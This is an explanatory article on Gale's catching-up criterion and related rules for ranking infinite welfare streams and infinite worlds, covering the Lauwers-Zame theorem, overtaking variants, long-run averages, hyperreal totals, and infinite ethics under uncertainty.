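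They generalise this into a compensation principle, which sets the compensation for a one-period delay equal to a stream's long-run average. Their ranking, limit-discounted utilitarianism, places x at or above y if the lim inf of the discounted difference, as δ rises to 1, is at least zero. If x catches up with y, this ranking also places x at or above y, though a strict preference can become a tie. It also ranks many pairs that Gale's criterion does not. The compensation principle, strong Pareto and a stronger form of the third axiom together determine how it ranks two streams whenever the differences between them have a finite sum or eventually repeat in a cycle.

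### Why some pairs stay unranked

Gale's ranking usually can't compare two arbitrary streams. If every level of both streams is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, D(T) is a random walk without drift. With probability 1 it goes arbitrarily far both above and below zero, so neither stream catches up with the other. This problem doesn't arise in growth models because their feasible paths are far from random.

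No explicit rule can rank every pair of infinite futures while keeping strong Pareto and finite anonymity. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that complete rankings with both properties exist, but his proof uses the Axiom of Choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that this reliance is unavoidable and that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached the same conclusion with a different proof. Economists now call this result the Lauwers-Zame theorem, and it holds even if every generation's welfare is either 0 or 1.

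Zame also argued that any ranking with finite anonymity must leave almost all pairs tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction with the same title, refuted this with a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and ranks one member strictly above the other in almost every pair. Zame had inferred that two sets are negligible together because each is negligible alone, which can fail for sets without a well-defined size. The mistake does not affect the theorem on explicit description. Gale's criterion still leaves almost all pairs tied or unranked, because the random-walk argument applies to it directly.

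Lauwers's survey explains the difficulty by treating each date as a voter. Date T supports stream x over stream y if x's total up to T is at least as large as y's. Under finite-time catching up, x is at least as good as y if all but finitely many dates support it. For x = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and y = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...), the odd dates support x and the even dates support y. A complete ranking of this kind would need a consistent rule for which side prevails in every possible split of the dates. Mathematicians call such a rule a free ultrafilter. The Axiom of Choice implies that free ultrafilters exist, but no one can specify one.

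### What the extensions add and what they cost

Fixed-step catching up compares two futures only at regularly spaced dates. It ranks x at least as high as y if, for some step k, D(k), D(2k), D(3k) and so on are all at least zero. It satisfies fixed-step anonymity and ranks more pairs than finite-time catching up, but it violates stationarity.

Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, objected that overtaking depends on the order in which we add up the periods. They compared (1.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) with (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), where the first stream's running total leads by 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and so on. They then reordered both streams in the same way, moving the second period to the front, the remaining even periods two places earlier, and the odd periods two places later. This gives (0, 0, 1.5, 0, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Now the second stream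 leads by 1, 2, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and so on, so the ranking reverses under both overtaking and Gale's criterion, although every generation has the same welfare as before. One could reply that generations have a natural order. Asheim and colleagues answer that the order of counting should not matter if we treat generations equally, and that the people within a generation have no natural order.

Their own rule ranks x at or above y if there is a finite set of periods such that x's total is at least as large as y's over every finite set containing it. Take (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) and (−1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ...). The first stream is ahead by 2 in period 1 and behind by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in later periods. These shortfalls never add up to more than 1, so the first stream has the larger total over any finite set that includes period 1. The weak ranking cannot compare these streams, because the second is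 better in every later period. Their rule keeps strong Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity, and reordering both streams in the same way does not change its rankings. But it cannot compare many pairs of streams that Gale's criterion ranks.

A different approach is to rank streams by their long-run (Cesàro) average, which is the limit of [x(1) + ... + x(T)]/T as T grows. The table shows how six rules rank the streams in four pairs.

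| Rule | (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) | (1, 0, 0, ...) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) | (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, ...) and (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and Mitra's weak ranking | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| Gale's criterion | First | Unranked | Tie | First |
| Fixed-step catching up | Tie | Second | First | First |
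| Generalized time-invariant overtaking | Unranked | Unranked | First | Unranked |
| Limit-discounted utilitarianism | First | Tie | Tie | First |
| Long-run average | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |

The long-run average ties all four pairs because a gain that becomes negligible when spread over all time does not affect it. For example, a benefit to only the first million generations leaves the average unchanged. In the growth example, utility on every good path tends to 1, so all good paths have the same average and the planner could not use it to choose between them.

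Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, accepts this insensitivity to get a complete ranking that is also continuous, meaning that arbitrarily small changes in welfare cannot overturn a strict preference. Diamond (1965) had shown that no such ranking satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Nakamura weakens the Pareto axiom to apply only when every generation gains at least some fixed positive amount. The other axioms are finite anonymity, continuity, a version of partial unit comparability for changes in a single period, and a new consistency axiom. The last compares truncated streams by letting each continue at its own average so far, instead of at zero. Among streams that have a long-run average, ranking by that average is the only complete ranking that satisfies all five axioms.

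Some bounded streams have no long-run average. If one generation at level 1 is followed by two at 0, four at 1, eight at 0 and so on, the running average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. Nakamura shows that the same axioms allow several complete rankings of all bounded streams, and that none of them ranks x below y if x catches up with y in finite time. Some of these rankings have explicit formulas. But if we also require that adding the same stream to both x and y never changes their ranking, Nakamura's existence proof relies on the Axiom of Choice, and it is still unknown whether an explicit ranking of this kind is possible.

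## Using the criterion to rank infinite futures and infinite worlds

Infinite ethics studies how moral theories that add up welfare should compare outcomes with infinitely many people, times or places. Writers in the field usually compare whole worlds, and they call anything that carries welfare a "location", whether it is a person, a date or a region of space. To apply Gale's criterion, we list the locations that two worlds share and let D(T) be one world's lead over the other in total welfare across the first T locations.

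Philosophers mostly came to the problem independently of growth theory. In his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Infinity in ethics* (2001), Peter Vallentyne says that economists discovered it first and that philosophers then discovered it twice. He gives the finite-time version of catching up. Lauwers and Vallentyne's *Infinite Utilitarianism* (2004) uses Gale's lim inf condition but credits it to Atsumi and von Weizsäcker. Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) presents strict overtaking as a well-known criterion and names no originator. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) does credit Gale, listing his 1967 paper among the sources of catching up and overtaking.

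### The verdict depends on the order

Dates come in a fixed order, but people do not. Imagine a world with infinitely many people at +1 and infinitely many at −1, and compare it with a world in which the same people are all at 0. The result depends on how we list them:

| Order of the list | Running difference | First world, by Gale's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1, ... | 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | Better |
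| −1, +1, −1, +1, ... | −1, 0, −1, 0, ... | Worse |
| +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, ... | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, ... | Better without limit |
| +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, ... | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, ... | Unranked |

Every person appears exactly once on each list, with the same welfare. The third list uses two people at +1 for each person at −1, which is possible because both groups are infinite. If we reverse its signs, the world becomes worse without limit. Strict overtaking leaves the first two cases unranked, but it gives opposite verdicts on the third list and its sign-reversed version.

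The order in which locations are listed makes no difference when two worlds differ at only finitely many of them. Every list eventually passes the last difference, and D(T) has the same value from then on. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that many ways of extending total welfare to infinite worlds work like this, so an agent who can affect only a finite part of the universe can reason as if nothing else existed. They add that improbable but possible physical scenarios in which our actions have infinite predictable effects remain a serious problem.

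### Requiring agreement on every list

Lauwers and Vallentyne require a world to catch up on every possible list before it ranks higher. They reject as incoherent a rule that requires only one such list, because it would make the world in the table both better and worse than the world at zero.

We can add up the gains and the losses from having x instead of y separately. If both sums are finite, D(T) tends to the gains minus the losses in any order, so x catches up when the gains are at least as large. If the gains are infinite and the losses finite, D(T) grows without limit in any order, so x catches up. If both are infinite, we can list enough losses to push D(T) below −1, then a gain, then enough losses to push it below −1 again, and so on. On that list x does not catch up with y. A similar list prevents y from catching up with x, so the pair is unranked.

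This rule can still compare worlds with infinite totals. For example, it ranks (0, 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) as equally good, because the first is lower by 1 at one location and higher by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at the others, which sums to 1. The rule closely resembles generalized time-invariant overtaking, but, like Gale's criterion, it ranks (1, 0, 0, ...) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) as equally good.

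Lauwers and Vallentyne also prove that its strict rankings are the same as those of a principle that Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed in 1997. Under that principle, one world is better than another if we can enlarge any finite set of locations to a finite set on which its total is higher by at least some fixed positive amount, and its total stays at least that much higher whichever finite set of locations we add next. For example, (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (1, 3, 1, 1, ...) because its total is higher by at least 1 on every finite set of three or more locations.

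The drawback is that any pair with infinite gains and infinite losses stays unranked. Lauwers and Vallentyne think this is right for locations without a natural order, and they derive it from a further principle about transfers. If a world is better than some alternative, it should remain better after any number of transfers from locations above zero to locations below zero, provided no location crosses zero. Suppose the world of +1s and −1s were better than the world at zero. We could pair each person at +1 with a person at −1 and transfer one unit within each pair. Everyone would end up at zero, so by the principle the world at zero would be better than itself. Lauwers and Vallentyne call the principle plausible but do not defend it at length.

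### People, times and places

Vallentyne and Kagan's second principle ranks more pairs by using the structure of time or space. Bostrom reports in *Infinite Ethics* (2011) that they suggest times and places arguably have an "essential natural order" and that people do not. He considers an immortal whose daily welfare is either 3, 2, 3, 2, ... or 4, 0, 4, 0, .... Relative to the second life, the first has infinite total gains and infinite total losses, so the rule that ignores order cannot compare them. When welfare is added up in the order of the days, the first life's lead is −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, ..., so Gale's criterion ranks it higher.

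Gale's criterion also needs a first day to count from, and there is none if the immortal has always existed. Vallentyne and Kagan's second principle avoids this problem by comparing totals over bounded stretches of time that can grow in either direction. The first life is better because its total is higher over any stretch of four days or more.

Even when there is a first date, moving it can reverse the ranking. Gale's criterion ranks (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) above (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). Once the first period has passed, the remaining streams are (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), and the criterion ranks the constant one higher.

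The difficulty is worse for space. Ord adds up welfare within a cube or sphere that grows from a chosen centre, and he concedes that this requires a privileged origin, which physical space is widely thought to lack. Suppose welfare on an endless line is +1 at every positive whole number, −1 at every negative one, and 0 at the number 0. We can compare this world with one where welfare is 0 everywhere by adding up welfare over longer and longer intervals around a centre. If the centre is 0, the worlds tie. If it is 1, the interval always contains two more positive positions than negative ones, so the first world is better by 2. If it is −1, the first world is worse by 2. Ord adds that relativity's more complex account of space and time causes further problems.

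Bostrom has a more basic objection to using places at all. He imagines a hotel with infinitely many rooms, where the guests' welfare, in order of room number, is either 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ... or 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, .... By Gale's criterion the first arrangement is better, and its lead in total welfare grows without limit as more rooms are counted. Yet the guests could turn the second arrangement into the first by swapping rooms, with nobody better or worse off. Bostrom thinks ranking one above the other conflicts with classical utilitarianism, for which it doesn't matter where people live, although he allows that some theories could accept this as a minor concession.

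Counting people instead of places or times can reverse the ranking of two worlds. Number the people 1, 2, 3, ..., and suppose that in world A person n has welfare −1 on each day before day n and +1 on each day from then on. World B is the same with the signs reversed. Each person in A has finitely many bad days and infinitely many good ones, so A is better for everyone. But on any day in A, only finitely many people are happy and infinitely many are suffering, so B is better on every day. Lauwers and Vallentyne cite a 1995 example of this kind by James Cain and conclude that a theory must first settle what its basic locations are. They regard people as the most natural choice for ethics. Wilkinson (2021) instead defends a version of Vallentyne and Kagan's approach that counts positions in space and time.

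### A stream that starts one period later

Under a ranking by date, a delay can also count as a very large loss. Ord takes the stream (1, 2, 3, ...) and inserts a neutral period at the front, giving (0, 1, 2, 3, ...). The delayed stream's cumulative total trails the original's by 1, then 2, then 3, and so on without limit, even though the delayed stream contains every level of the original.

Ord points out that any version of the Pareto principle requires the delayed stream to rank lower, even though this looks like a bias against later times. Taking one unit away from every period of (1, 2, 3, ...) gives the same stream as the delay, (0, 1, 2, ...), and makes every period worse off. A stream records only the level at each date, so a ranking of streams cannot treat the two cases differently. A theory that counts people could distinguish them, because a delay that leaves everyone's welfare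 unchanged makes nobody worse off.

Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero used a similar case in 2000 to argue against Pareto itself. They imagined a soccer team with infinitely many players, whose talents are ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, .... Training raises each player's talent by one unit, but the team then has the same pattern of talent as before, so Hamkins and Montero concluded that it is no better.

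Lauwers and Vallentyne reply with a team whose players all have talent 0. Raising one player to 1 increases the total from 0 to 1, so the team improves. Raising all the others to 1 can't make it worse, as Hamkins and Montero accept. A team of 1s is therefore better than a team of 0s. Now add the talents ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ... to both teams, position by position. The team of 0s becomes the soccer team before training, and the team of 1s becomes the team after training. If adding the same amounts to both teams never changes their ranking, training must have improved the team.

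Hamkins and Montero could consistently reject this last condition, as Lauwers and Vallentyne acknowledge, but they would then have to give up Gale's criterion and any other ranking based only on gains and losses.

### Hyperreal totals

Gale's criterion compares two streams without giving either a value. Ord gives each stream a total, using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. The total is the sequence of the stream's running totals, treated as a single number. For (1, 1, 1, ...) the running totals are 1, 2, 3, ..., and Ord writes this infinite number as ω. The stream (2, 2, 2, ...) then totals 2ω, and (0, 1, 1, ...) totals ω − 1. A stream with 1 at the square-numbered dates and 0 elsewhere totals √ω, rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω.

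Comparing two such totals requires a free ultrafilter, which determines which sets of dates count as large. Stream x has the greater total if D(T) is above zero on a large set of dates. A set that leaves out only finitely many dates is large on every free ultrafilter. If a set leaves out infinitely many dates, the omitted dates are large instead on some free ultrafilter. So x has the greater total on every free ultrafilter exactly when D(T) is above zero at all but finitely many dates, which is strict overtaking, as Ord notes.

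Gale's version is the same kind of test but ignores infinitesimal differences, which are smaller in size than every positive real number. Suppose that on every ultrafilter x's total is at least y's or falls short by only an infinitesimal amount. Then for every positive real number ε, the dates at which D(T) is at least −ε form a large set on every ultrafilter, so they include all but finitely many dates. The lim inf of D(T) is therefore at least zero. The argument also works in reverse, so the two conditions are equivalent.

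The total of (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), for instance, is 1 − 1/2^ω, which is infinitesimally less than the total of (1, 0, 0, ...). Strict overtaking counts this difference, but Gale's criterion does not. For (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), the first total minus the second is 1 if the odd dates form a large set and 0 if the even dates do. Gale's criterion ranks the first stream strictly higher because it is not behind on any ultrafilter and is one unit ahead on some. Ord's approach leaves it indeterminate whether the first stream is better, since he treats a claim as settled only if it holds on every ultrafilter.

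Ord says the overtaking criterion is probably simpler for anyone who wants only a ranking. But totals also show how much better one stream is than another, as a difference or a ratio, and they can be combined with probabilities. For example, an even chance of (2, 2, 2, ...) or (0, 0, 0, ...) has an expected total of ω, the same as (1, 1, 1, ...) for certain.

However, some totals depend on the ultrafilter. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... is ω/2 + 1/2 under some ultrafilters and −ω/2 under others. Choosing one ultrafilter would make the ranking complete, but the Lauwers-Zame theorem means that nobody could describe that ranking explicitly. Ord also has no principled reason to add up to ω instead of ω/2, which would also cover every finite date. And since the totals come from running totals, they still depend on the order of the locations.

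### Choosing between uncertain prospects

Bostrom objects that a mere ranking of worlds cannot guide choices under uncertainty, because it doesn't show how much better one world is than another. Gale's criterion can partly meet this objection if we apply it to the expected welfare in each period. Arntzenius (2014) similarly proposed comparing expected utilities instead of utilities. A gamble that gives (2, 2, 2, ...) with probability p and (0, 0, 0, ...) otherwise has an expected welfare of 2p in every period, so the criterion ranks it above getting (1, 1, 1, ...) for certain whenever p is above one half.

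The same method applies to an example from Bostrom. One option yields (1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 10, ...) for certain. The other is a gamble that yields the better stream (4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, ...) with probability p and (1, 1, 1, ...) otherwise. Bostrom asks how large p must be for the gamble to be at least as good. Welfare under the certain option rises by an average of one unit per period, while expected welfare under the gamble rises by only p. The gamble therefore falls behind without limit at any p below 1, and is better only when p is 1.

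If there are finitely many possible states of the world and x catches up with y in every one, this method also ranks x at least as high as y. The expected running difference is a weighted average of finitely many sequences, each with a lim inf of at least zero, so its lim inf is also at least zero, by the same inequality that makes Gale's ranking transitive.

The argument can fail when there are infinitely many states. Let state s have probability 2^(−s), for s = 1, 2, 3, .... In state s, let D(T) be 1 at every date except T = s, where it is −2^(s+1). Every state has a single bad date, after which x stays ahead by 1, so x is strictly better in every state. But at each date T, there is a probability of 2^(−T) that this is the bad date. The expected running difference is

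(1 − 2^(−T)) × 1 + 2^(−T) × (−2^(T+1)) = −1 − 2^(−T),

which is always below −1. Applied to expected welfare, Gale's criterion therefore ranks y strictly higher. Although x recovers in every state, there is no date by which it has recovered in all of them. Putting a limit on welfare in each period would not solve the problem, because a large deficit can also build up gradually.

A theory could drop expected welfare and hold that whatever is better in every state is better overall. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, examine a conflict between that principle and the Pareto principle that whatever is better for everyone is better overall. For an example, suppose that, with the same probabilities, person s loses (2s − 1) × 2^s units in state s and person s − 1, if there is one, gains (2s − 2) × 2^s. At most two people's welfare changes, and the total falls by 2^s,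 so every state is worse. But person n has an expected loss of 2n − 1 from state n and an expected gain of 2n from state n + 1. Everyone's expected welfare therefore rises by 1, and Gale's criterion, applied to expected welfare, ranks the change as an improvement. Hong and Russell show that the conflict also affects many non-utilitarian theories and many decision theories that do not use expected value.

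Uncertainty can cause problems even when the population is finite. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the future's value that expected value theory cannot evaluate, even with several extensions proposed by others. He shows that a stronger extension can evaluate it.
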